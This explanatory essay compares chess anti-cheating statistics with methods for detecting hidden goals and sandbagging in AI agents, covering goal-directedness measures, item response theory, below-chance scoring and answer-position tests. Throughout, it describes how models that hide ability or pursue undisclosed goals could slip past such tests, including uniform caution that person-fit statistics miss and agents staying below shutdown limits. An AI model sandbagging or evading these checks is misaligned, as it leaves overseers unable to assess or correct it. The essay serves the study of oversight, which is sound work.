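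A lasting change in an honest player's style would cause more false alarms than a short streak. If new openings or a faster time control raised his average area by 0.57 standard deviations, his games would resemble those of the cheat at a strength of 0.50, and the test would flag him within 60 games nearly half the time. Outdated ratings cause the same problem for Regan's method, and in both cases more games make it worse.

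The test needs so many comparison games that keeping them up to date is difficult. The cut-off that 1% of honest games exceed rose from 18.3 with 100 comparison games to 20.0 with 400 and 21.0 with 800, so a test with only 100 would treat too many honest games as rare. A player with 80 serious games a year would need ten years to provide 800, and might have been much weaker when the oldest ones were played.

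### A cheat who knows the test

Turk and Polson's simulated cheats do not react to the test. *The Problem of Catching Chess Cheaters* (2014) instead treats detection as a contest between the cheat and the detector, because officials cannot assume they know the cheat's strategy. The cheat might always play the engine's first choice, pick at random from its top three or choose among all moves above a certain value. A reader commenting below the article cites a principle from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

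A cheat who knew the timing test could ask for help in the hard position itself. He could also balance a good move after one hard position with a good move before another, so that the two areas cancel out. Or he could track his own running total and play honestly whenever it rose too high. The first method might lose him none of the engine's value, since the hard position is often where he most needs help. The others would make him give up some of that value, so the test could still limit how much he gains.

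### Why a silent test does not show innocence

If the alarm stays silent, what officials can conclude depends on how the player might have been cheating. Suppose an arbiter thinks there is a 50% chance that a player is cheating, and 40 games pass without an alarm. The simulated power figures give these new probabilities:

| Suspected help per game of 40 moves | Probability of cheating after no alarm |
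|---|---|
| 5 moves or fewer | About 50% |
| 8 moves | 46% |
| 12 moves | 17% |
| 20 moves | Close to 0% |

The absence of an alarm is good evidence against heavy use of the engine, if the simulation is realistic, but almost no evidence against light use. If a bettor's fortune falls to a tenth of a cent, these particular bets lost money, as they usually would against a careful cheat too, so the result does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 in the player's favour.

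Turk and Polson warn that the absence of an alarm does not prove a player innocent. They simulated 400 honest matches at about the accuracy of Nakamura, whom Kramnik had accused over a winning streak, and the test raised no alarms. This suggests that strong, aggressive play does not set off the test by itself, but it does not show that Nakamura played honestly, because they did not analyse his actual moves.

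In *Littlewood's Law* (2013), Regan addressed a related criticism, that his test misses players who cheat on only a few critical moves. He replied that a case should be closed if the test result is not statistically significant. That is a sound rule for deciding whether statistics alone justify a penalty, but an arbiter with a separate reason for suspicion should keep watching the player.

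## What a test for hidden goals in AI agents would need

An arbiter who keeps watching a suspected cheat at least knows what the player wants, which is to win. The overseer of an AI agent may suspect an undisclosed goal and have no idea what it is. Chess officials also have other advantages that the overseer may lack:

| What chess officials have | What an AI's overseer has |
|---|---|
| A rating that the player earned in supervised games | Test scores, which go out of date with each new version and which the agent may have lowered on purpose |
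| An evaluator far stronger than the players, with no stake in the result | Often only a judge that is weaker than the agent or closely related to it |
| A complete list of legal moves | A complete list for narrow choices, such as picking from approved suppliers, but not for writing a program or a report |
| One known objective | Several objectives, some of them unwritten |
| Many comparable players, nearly all honest | Many copies of one model, which would probably share any hidden goal |

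A company may run a million copies of an agent and still have no honest agents to compare it with. *What Laws Act on the Mind?* (Regan, 2019) describes a collection of 10.6 million chess positions from games by 58,000 players. If 1 in 5,000 players cheated, the collection would include about 12 cheats, too few to distort the averages. But an agent's copies all come from the same training, so a goal instilled by that training would affect the average too, and comparing one copy with the rest would not reveal it. The overseer could use an older version or another developer's agent instead, but those differ in ability, and nobody has established that they are honest.

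Mistakes are harder to define when an agent has several objectives. In chess, a move that loses 30 centipawns is a worse move. But an agent that picks the more expensive supplier may have served a hidden goal, or it may have correctly inferred that the buyer cares about prompt delivery.

### Why high ability is not suspicious

Regan's test detects play that is too good for the player's rating. When the rating is in doubt, the tester can use an upper bound, as Regan and Haworth suggest. Regan did this when he treated Ivanov as a 2700-rated player. For an agent that may be superhuman, the only safe upper bound is close to perfect play, so the agent can hardly exceed it by enough to look suspicious. Suppose an agent makes the best choice in all 200 of its decisions. Its z-score is 14 if the null model assigned that choice a 50% probability each time, 3.2 if it assigned 95%, and only 1.4 if it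 assigned 99%.

Developers build new agents to outperform old ones, so a higher score than the previous version's is the intended result. It could still be a sign that the agent hid some ability in earlier tests, but detecting that calls for different methods. A hidden goal need not improve the agent's work, so an overseer looking for one has to measure which outcomes the agent's choices favour.

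### Measuring how well a goal predicts choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this kind, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Under MEG, a decision is more goal-directed with respect to a utility function the better it can be predicted by assuming that it optimises that function.

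For a single decision, the hypothesis predicts:

probability of an option = exp(β × its expected utility) / the sum of the same term over all options

The number β represents competence. At zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it picks the best option more and more reliably. For any given average utility, this formula describes the most random behaviour that achieves it, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. The measure uses the β that best predicts the agent's choices and compares the result with a uniform guess:

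MEG = average of ln(predicted probability of the option chosen) − ln(1 / number of options)

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves in one of those directions. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, or 0.69. The terms for moving towards and away from the cheese are then 2 and ½, which give probabilities of 80% and 20%, matching the mouse's behaviour. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the MEG is 0.19.

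| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. The score reflects how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and a mouse can't avoid the cheese so reliably without responding to where it is. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would separate the two cases. An overseer might prefer to score them the same, since an agent that consistently works against an outcome is as concerning as one that works towards it.

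A MEG score can also be read as evidence against random behaviour. If someone bets using the 80% prediction, at odds that would be fair if the mouse moved at random, a typical run of 50 choices multiplies their money by about 15,000. But an honest agent's choices are also far from random, so a test for hidden goals needs a different baseline. The overseer would have to replace the uniform guess with a prediction of what an agent with only the disclosed goals would do.

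#### When the utility is unknown

If the overseer has no particular goal in mind, the measure is the highest score across a class of utility functions. Finding it is trivial for the mouse if the overseer assumes that only the cheese matters, because the mouse can only want the cheese, avoid it or be indifferent to it. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to represent the utility function. Training may not find the best function, so the resulting score is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

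One of their experiments shows how this search could produce a false accusation. An agent had to cross a small grid to a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for its real goal fell, since more kinds of behaviour would do well. Its score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent took the shortest route, and so appeared to want only the nearest squares of the goal area. An overseer could easily mistake this for a private goal, although the agent was doing what its task required.

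The choice of what to measure matters just as much. If the utility can depend on the agent's own actions, any completely predictable agent gets the maximum score, because a utility function could reward whatever it does. If the overseer leaves out the outcome the agent is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that observational data are not enough, because the calculation requires trying other behaviour in the same environment.

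Another of their results is more encouraging. If an agent's choices can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. An agent that favours a supplier to make its owner rich in five years would therefore leave a trace in this year's orders, provided the overseer measures everything through which the agent's choices could affect the owner's wealth.

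### How this compares with Regan's model

MEG and Regan's model both start with a value for every option and one or two numbers for competence, then calculate how often a fallible player or agent would choose each option. For a single decision, MEG uses the standard formula that Regan found unsuitable for chess.

The choice of formula affects what counts as a strange mistake. In the earlier illustration with three moves, Regan's reference player finds the best move 77% of the time and makes the one-pawn mistake 0.2% of the time. The standard formula, adjusted to give the same 77%, gives that mistake a probability of 1.2%. An overseer with the wrong formula could therefore misread an agent's ordinary errors as a preference for or against something.

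Regan takes the goal as given and tests whether a player's moves are better than their rating predicts. MEG estimates competence from the choices themselves, so it cannot show that an agent is better than expected. A grandmaster and a cheat with an engine would both score high on MEG for the goal of winning. Unlike Regan's test, MEG can compare how well different goals explain the same choices.

### An illustrative search for a favoured supplier

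Suppose an agent buys parts for a company and often has to choose between two equally good suppliers, A and B. An honest agent would choose each half the time. The z-score for a preference for A after n choices is:

z = 2 × (share of choices that went to A − 0.5) × √n

If the agent chooses A 55% of the time, its z-score will on average reach 5, FIDE's threshold for in-person games without other evidence, after about 2,500 choices. At 60% it takes 625 choices, and at 52% more than 15,000. About half of all agents with a 55% preference would still be below 5 after 2,500 choices. Catching nine in ten of them would take about 3,900.

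Even with exactly the right utility function, a 55% preference has a MEG of only 0.005, compared with 0.19 for the mouse. A preference can therefore score low on each choice and still move a lot of money over thousands of orders.

The overseer may not have suspected A in advance. If she searches 1,000 possible goals, such as favouring local firms or firms with a particular owner, the chance that at least one reaches 5 by luck rises from 1 in 3.5 million to as much as 1 in 3,500. A z-score of 5 is then only as convincing as 3.4 in a single test. She could raise the threshold to 6.2, which a 55% preference reaches after about 3,800 choices. Even with a million possible goals, she would need a threshold of 7.2 and about 5,200 choices for the same preference. An agent that makes thousands of similar choices therefore provides enough data to correct for the look-elsewhere effect, although no threshold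 helps if the real goal is not on the list.

### Equal options and the 50% assumption

The example's bigger weakness is its assumption that an honest agent splits its choices evenly. Chess players don't, even between moves that the engine rates exactly equal. Ken Regan (2012) reports in *When is a Law “Natural”?* that they choose the move the engine lists first about 58% of the time, at every rating level and even when both moves are blunders. Against a 50% null model, honest players with this habit would reach a z-score of 5 after about 1,000 such choices.

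An AI agent may have similar habits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, found its way through grids to a goal square. In one grid, two routes were equally short, but one passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. In another grid with a useless key, it nearly always reached the goal, but 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

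This resembles the supplier example, since the model's preference shows mainly in its errors and its choices between equally good options. The model may favour the key only because keys are usually useful in games, which would make the preference a habit rather than a hidden plan. Researchers would also need to compare the 67.3% with how often the model takes the same route when there is no key. To find out how well a test separates habits from hidden goals, they would have to plant a goal in a model.

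An overseer can rule out some habits by changing details that should not matter. Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated their grids, made other changes that left the difficulty the same, and found no significant differences in performance. The overseer in the supplier example could list A and B in random order or swap their names. If the preference follows the position on the list, it probably has nothing to do with the supplier.

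### Options that only look equal

Randomising the list doesn't help if A really is better in a way the overseer can't see. Suppose the agent correctly detects in 10% of orders that A is less likely to deliver late, and chooses at random in the rest. It then picks A in 10% + 45% = 55% of orders. An honest agent would therefore produce the same pattern that looked like a hidden preference, and its z-score would reach 5 after 2,500 choices. More data would make the mistaken accusation look stronger, as happens in chess when a player's rating is out of date.

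She could allow for what she doesn't know about the options by treating any preference for A of up to 55% as honest. An agent that chose A 60% of the time would then need about 2,500 choices to reach a score of 5, instead of 625. An agent that kept its preference at 55% or below would go undetected however many orders she examined. If she knew less about the options, she would have to raise the 55% limit, which would let an agent with a stronger hidden preference go undetected too.

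Chess tests solve this problem by using engines that are much stronger than the players. Regan and Haworth say the evaluator need not be omniscient, but they want it to be 200 to 400 Elo points stronger than the players it judges, which means an expected score of 76% to 91% against them. The overseer of a superhuman agent would need a similar advantage over the agent.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

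Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, even with a perfect evaluator. In their view, such measures show only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve a mouse that can't affect the outcome. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any other. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, left and right are equally good ways to reach it. These cases are not very damaging to MEG, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that it is zero for any utility the agent cannot influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this makes all behaviour equally goal-directed, and that whether the mouse influences anything depends on how the observer describes the situation. But zero is a sensible score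 for behaviour that provides no evidence either way.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. The agent that chooses A over B might favour A itself, companies in A's region or companies that pay its developer. If A pays the developer, and B doesn't and is in another region, the agent's choices between them fit all three goals equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become impractical when several agents respond to one another, as they often do outside laboratories.

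The best reply is that dependence on the observer is manageable when it is explicit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the interpretation in such a measure is explicit and relative to a set of candidate objectives. Two overseers who agree on the candidates, the data and the method should get the same answer. Regan's z-scores also depend on a choice of engine and an estimate of the player's strength, but officials still find them useful. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that goal-directedness measures can be useful in practice if their users state their assumptions clearly.

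That reply doesn't establish the agent's goal. *The Veto Variable* acknowledges that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, which may not be the agent's own. The overseer can narrow the possibilities by finding choices that the agent would make differently depending on its goal, such as one between A and another company in the same region. She may also be able to act before she knows the goal, because all three explanations of the preference for A would justify taking that choice away from the agent.

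### Other models as evaluators

An overseer who can't judge the options herself could ask another AI model to do it. According to research reviewed in *The Oversight Game* (2025), weaker language models can judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability is too large. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) finds that a weaker model can criticise a stronger model's work more easily than it can label or judge it. A critic might notice that the agent ignored A's late deliveries, but the supplier test requires judging whether A and B are equally good overall.

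The evaluator may also need to know what to look for. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models performed close to chance on one monitoring task, but models did much better once researchers told them what to compare. An overseer looking for an unknown goal can't give such precise instructions.

Agreement among several models may not be independent evidence either. Regan had seen the same preference for first-listed moves with another engine, Toga II, but discounted this because Rybka and Toga II may both derive from the program Fruit. AI models with similar training could likewise share a blind spot, or even a goal. A stronger model from the same developer would have the required ability, but the overseer could not assume it had no stake in the result.

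Human review needs testing as well. A Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, assumed that people would oversee AI systems at least as effectively as they oversee employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes this assumption as "asserted, not demonstrated" and lists ways reviewers fail, such as trusting automated systems too much and getting used to alerts. An overseer could measure such failures by including, among the choices under review, some for which she already knows the right answer.

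### The same model in other contexts

A model can also serve as its own comparison. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first tested how well models performed separate parts of a task, then calculated how well they should do on the whole task if they used those abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

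In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring ability would give 18 cm, and the model achieves 17 cm. It scores 2/3 because it gained 2 of the 3 cm available above random choice. The models in the study consistently took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most did not use their full ability.

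This method doesn't require an evaluator as capable as the model, but the researchers used simple tasks with known answers and measured only the goal in the prompt. A low score could come from a hidden goal or from a habit of keeping answers short. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's ability, which could happen if the model held back on the separate parts.

For the supplier agent, a more direct comparison would show the model the same offers with the names removed. If it chooses A 50% of the time without names and 55% with them, the names affect its choices. This is stronger evidence than the original 55% because the offers are equally good in both conditions. A's name may still carry useful information, such as a reputation for delivering on time, so the overseer would have to give the model that information separately.

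There is a limit to what behaviour in one setting can reveal about another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the cases anyone has observed, the first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients on another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI could hold either of two beliefs about how blood pressure affects treatment, and both fit all the observed cases perfectly:

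| What the AI believes | Success of the first treatment in the new patients | Success of the second treatment in the new patients |
|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 20% | 80% |
| Second possibility | 80% | 40% |

Nobody could tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out some choices, generally more easily when the new conditions were already common in the old data. Their result assumes that observers know what the AI is trying to achieve. If the goal is also uncertain, observers can usually learn even less from past choices, so the most useful comparisons change only one detail at a time.

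With enough of these comparisons, the overseer might be able to fill the gap with the agent's own predictions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover an agent's predictions about its environment from the choices it makes when pursuing many different goals. The recovered predictions become more accurate as the agent becomes more competent, whereas oversight usually gets harder. She could use them to estimate whether the agent expects A and B to perform equally well. But the method depends on the agent competently pursuing whatever goal she sets, and an agent with a hidden goal might not.

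### Later outcomes

The suppliers' deliveries provide evidence that does not depend on any model's judgment, but small differences take many orders to detect. Suppose A delivers 92% of orders on time and B delivers 90%. The overseer would need about 3,200 orders from each supplier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An agent that could already predict the difference would have a good reason to choose A every time.

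The agent's choices can also distort the comparison. If it sends A the easy orders, A will look more reliable than it is. The overseer could prevent this by deciding some of the apparent ties with a coin flip and comparing how A and B perform on those orders. If A performs no better than B, the agent's preference for A is harder to explain as good judgment.

Outcomes are less useful when the harm is rare, comes years later or is never recorded. A supplier might deliver perfect parts on time while passing the company's designs to a competitor. For choices like these, the overseer could settle every apparent tie by coin flip, whether or not she suspects the agent. The company loses nothing if the options really are equal, but otherwise it loses the benefit of anything the agent knows that she doesn't.

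## Tests for AI systems that hide ability

On a test with an answer key, the overseer can tell which answer is best, which she could not do in the supplier example. This makes sandbagging the closest AI counterpart to engine assistance in chess. To detect either, an evaluator compares the errors made with those expected at a given ability, as Regan's model does using a player's rating. Chess officials look for too few errors, while an overseer who suspects sandbagging looks for too many, or for errors that are inconsistent with one another.

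She lacks the rating. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is relative to a model's ability, which may be unknown. Exam statisticians have a partial solution, because they often have to judge a candidate from a single set of answers.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker from one table of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items. Their response model is:

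probability of passing an item = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it passes 73% of the time when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. When a is 1, this is the Elo formula in different units, with the item as the opponent and one unit of ability equal to about 174 rating points.

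For their sandbagging experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. A model passes an item by refusing the request, so "ability" here means strictness. The researchers told the models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The models hid their usual willingness to comply rather than a skill, so their estimated ability went up instead of down. The auditor has to decide whether the answers are consistent with one another, which is the same statistical problem whether estimated ability rises or falls.

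Chess databases contain thousands of players. There are far fewer language models, so the calculation exaggerates how well some items discriminate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%.

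### Checking whether the answers fit together

A person-fit statistic measures whether a pattern of passes and failures is plausible for a test-taker of the estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z, which dates from 1985:

l_z = Σ(x − P)w / √ΣP(1 − P)w², where w = ln(P / (1 − P))

For each item, x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the probability of a pass at the estimated ability. The weight w is positive for items the model will probably pass, negative for items it will probably fail, and zero when the two are equally likely. Failing a very easy item therefore lowers l_z sharply.

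Without its weights, l_z would be Regan's z-score for matches. But Regan takes the rating from earlier results, while l_z uses an ability estimated from the same answers it tests. Fitting that estimate brings the expected number of passes close to the actual number, so an unweighted z-score would always be near zero. The weights let l_z detect an odd pattern of answers, but it still can't detect a change in overall level.

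Suppose a test has 20 blatantly harmful requests, which a model of average strictness refuses 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which it refuses 10% of the time. All 40 items have the same discrimination parameter, a = 1.

| Behaviour | Blatant requests refused | Subtle requests refused | Estimated ability | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra caution everywhere | 20 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
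| Extra caution in one category of harm | 18 | 12 | 2.2 | −3.6 |

Both cautious models refuse 30 requests, so they get the same estimated ability. A model that strict should comply with only about 1% of blatant requests, or 0.2 out of 20. The selectively cautious model complies with two, which reveals that its caution is selective. The uniformly cautious model looks the same as one that is always that strict.

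### The cutoff and what it caught

*Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) explains that l_z varies less than the bell curve implies, because estimating ability from the same answers absorbs some of the random variation. A cutoff taken from the bell curve, such as −1.28 to flag 10% of honest models, therefore flags too few test-takers. Sinharay's correction subtracts the absorbed part from the variance, which changes the example's l_z from −3.6 to −3.8.

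Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the cutoff from data. Of 171 models without the cautious instructions, 10% had an l_z of −0.87 or lower, so they flagged any run at or below that value. The table shows how many sandbagging runs this caught. The researchers worded the instruction plainly, as a persona for the model to adopt, or with an incentive.

| When the model was to be cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
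|---|---|---|---|
| In its weakest category of harm | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| On every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The contrast between selective and uniform caution is clear, but the individual rates are imprecise. Where the test caught ten runs out of ten, the true rate could be as low as about 70%. The test caught 19% of runs with uniform caution under the plain and persona wordings, not much more than the 10% of ordinary models it flags by mistake.

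A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high to justify an accusation. If 1 in 100 models sandbagged selectively and the test caught 93% of them, only about 9% of the flagged models would be sandbagging. The false-positive rate could be higher for a new model, because the 171 models used to set the cutoff were also used in setting the item difficulties. And nobody has established that all 171 were behaving normally.

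An honest model can also have an uneven record. If its developer trained it especially hard to refuse questions about weapons, it might seem selectively cautious. Combining different benchmarks would make this problem worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three abilities together explained 77%. A low l_z therefore justifies examining the failed items, but it is not yet evidence of a motive.

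### Comparing a model with its own past

Uniform caution is easier to detect when there is an earlier ability estimate to compare against, which serves the same purpose as a chess rating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 items and flagged any change large enough for a test of that length to detect reliably. Uniform caution had raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the selective kinds.

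This ability-shift test caught 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that l_z had missed. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. Using both also produces more false alarms, since either test can flag an honest model.

The earlier estimate also has to reflect the model's full ability, because a model that has always held back will show no change, just as a player who has cheated for years will show none. A change may also come from an ordinary update, so the auditor needs to know whether the developer has altered the model.

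### Matching models by their answers

A company could also hide ability by submitting one model for testing and releasing another. Two models with similar scores may still fail different items, which gives the auditor a way to tell them apart.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all 8,911 pairs of models in a set of 134. A 40-item ability test separated 99.5% of the pairs on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities on every benchmark, but the two models in each pair still had different results on at least 284 of about 5,000 items, with a median of 1,052.

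To test the matching, the researchers collected new answers from 16 online services to 500 chosen items. They matched 13 of 14 distinct models to the right earlier record. They also correctly declined to separate two listings that appeared to be the same model under different names.

A mismatch is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how often the same model's results differ when a test is repeated. The median rate was 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on another, where the scoring was more sensitive to small changes in wording. One service's results differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of items, while repeated sampling predicted 2.0%. Its behaviour had clearly changed, but the comparison can't show whether anyone had replaced the model or why.

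### Why a score below chance reveals knowledge

Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking an illness. Suppose a man claims to have lost his memory. An examiner shows him 100 pictures, then shows each one again beside a new picture and asks which he has seen before. If he remembers nothing, he should get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5. If he gets only 30 right, he has almost certainly recognised many of the pictures and avoided choosing them, because someone guessing would score that low less than once in 20,000 tests.

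This test requires only the probability of guessing correctly, not an earlier record or an estimate of ability. A score far enough below chance is strong evidence of deliberate failure. But Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that even people who feign illness rarely score below chance, so a higher score doesn't show that the person was trying.

Cacioli tested whether three small language models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law.

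Two of the models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the general instruction to underperform but could avoid right answers when given a clearer one. When they were told to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's score in economics fell from 54.6% to 2.4%, and Phi's fell from 52.2% to 3.0%. Llama followed the general instruction, but in a way that a test for below-chance scores could not detect.

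### Favouring certain answer positions

Llama gave 58% of its answers as E or F, wherever the correct answer was. Cacioli measured this with position entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its answers over the ten positions:

position entropy = −Σ q ln q / ln 10

Here q is the share of answers at each position. The entropy is 1 if the model uses all ten positions equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. Llama's entropy fell from 0.977 under normal instructions to 0.793 when it was told to underperform. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, it scored 32.7 percentage points higher when told to underperform than under normal instructions.

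If the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that ignores the question and always answers E will be right about 10% of the time, which is chance level. The test borrowed from psychology checks for scores below chance, so it failed here even though Llama was underperforming.

The original questions kept their options in a fixed order, so the wrong answers at E and F might simply have been tempting. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a follow-up that rotated the options on 2,000 questions. When Llama was told to underperform, its entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681. It chose E 51.2% of the time before rotation and 49.9% after, so the preference followed the position. It answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

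Individual answers were less stable. Llama gave the same letter before and after rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it was following positions. That result was ambiguous, but the nearly unchanged overall distribution is still good evidence that Llama preferred certain positions. This evidence comes from only one model because Qwen and Phi again barely responded to the instruction.

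Position entropy also gives little evidence of why a model's answers have changed. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave two Llama models six different instructions to do badly. One was to identify the most likely answer and then choose another. Under that instruction, the models chose option I 99.9% and 87.4% of the time, and they always chose I when Cacioli showed them no question. They may simply have failed to follow the two-step instruction.

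Under the ordinary instruction to underperform, both models again crowded their answers into a few positions, but they still did better on easier questions. Low entropy therefore doesn't mean a model has ignored the questions. Cacioli recommends separate checks of a model's answer positions and its sensitivity to difficulty, just as psychologists use separate scales for careless responding and exaggerated symptoms. The auditor would also need to know how often unusual but honest prompts lower the entropy, but that false-positive rate is unknown.

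### Larger models that did score below chance

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked larger models to score at a given percentage of their ability on 250 four-option reasoning questions. The least common correct letter was the answer to 23.7% of the questions, so a model that ignored the questions would score at least 23.7% on average, whichever letters it picked.

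| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | – |

A score of 1.2% is three right answers out of 250. A model that ignored the questions would average at least 59 right answers, with a standard deviation of 6.7, so three is more than eight standard deviations below that average. The score also gives a rough estimate of how much the model knows. If the model avoids every answer it knows is right and guesses the rest, a score of 1.2% means it knows about 95% of the answers, which is close to its normal score.

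Claude's 22.4%, by contrast, is only half a standard deviation below the floor, too small a gap to show that it hid any ability. The test also cannot detect a model that hides its ability but stays above the floor. When GPT-5.6 was told to answer as a beginner, it scored 32% and spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters, so neither its score nor its answer positions would have looked suspicious.

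### Comparing errors with those of a weaker model

An overseer can also check whether a low-scoring model fails the same questions as a model that is actually weak. Gan and colleagues modified Qwen3.5-4B so they could lower its score to a chosen level. They compared it with Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model with about the same score on the reasoning questions. They used the results of six models to divide the questions into three levels of difficulty.

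| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% |
| Original with lowered score | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% |
| Smaller model | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% |

The lowered model did slightly worse than the smaller one on easy questions but much better on hard ones, which is the mismatch an overseer would look for. The comparison is rough because the lowered model answered only half of the questions, while the smaller one answered all of them. Answer positions also distinguished the two models. The lowered model chose one letter for 46% of its answers, while the smaller model chose no letter for more than 28%.

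Classifying individual errors was less useful. Two people sorted the mistakes in 740 answers by type, such as a wrong method or a calculation error, and found almost the same mix in the two models' reasoning answers. On tasks that required commands to software tools, even the overall pattern did not distinguish the two models, because the lowered model's errors closely resembled the smaller model's. A natural-looking pattern of errors is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing its best.

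### An agent that knows the danger limit

These tests look for errors that are hard to explain by lack of ability. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how a rational sandbagger would behave and tests whether an agent's scores fit that behaviour. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. In the survival version, the process can end early if the running total of rewards crosses a limit.

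The simulated agent faces 50 safety tests. In each, it chooses one of five actions and receives a danger score from 0 to 90, which it aims to make as high as possible. Its most dangerous action averages 78.4 and its safest 2.4. If its total score reaches a set limit, the evaluators shut it down and it loses all its gains. If it stays below the limit, it can then use its most dangerous action without supervision for a further period.

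When the limit is 200 and the tests are followed by 100 unsupervised steps, release is worth an average of 7,840 points to the agent, while it can gain less than 200 during the tests, so its best strategy is to switch to the safest action early. When the limit is 1,000, it uses its favourite action for about five to ten tests before becoming more careful.

The statistical test compares two explanations of the scores:

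likelihood ratio = probability of the scores if the agent is incapable / probability if it is sandbagging optimally

Dyer and colleagues make sandbagging the null hypothesis and reject it if the ratio is high enough. Wrongly rejecting it therefore means clearing an AI system that is sandbagging, whereas in chess, where the null hypothesis is honest play, the same error means accusing an honest player.

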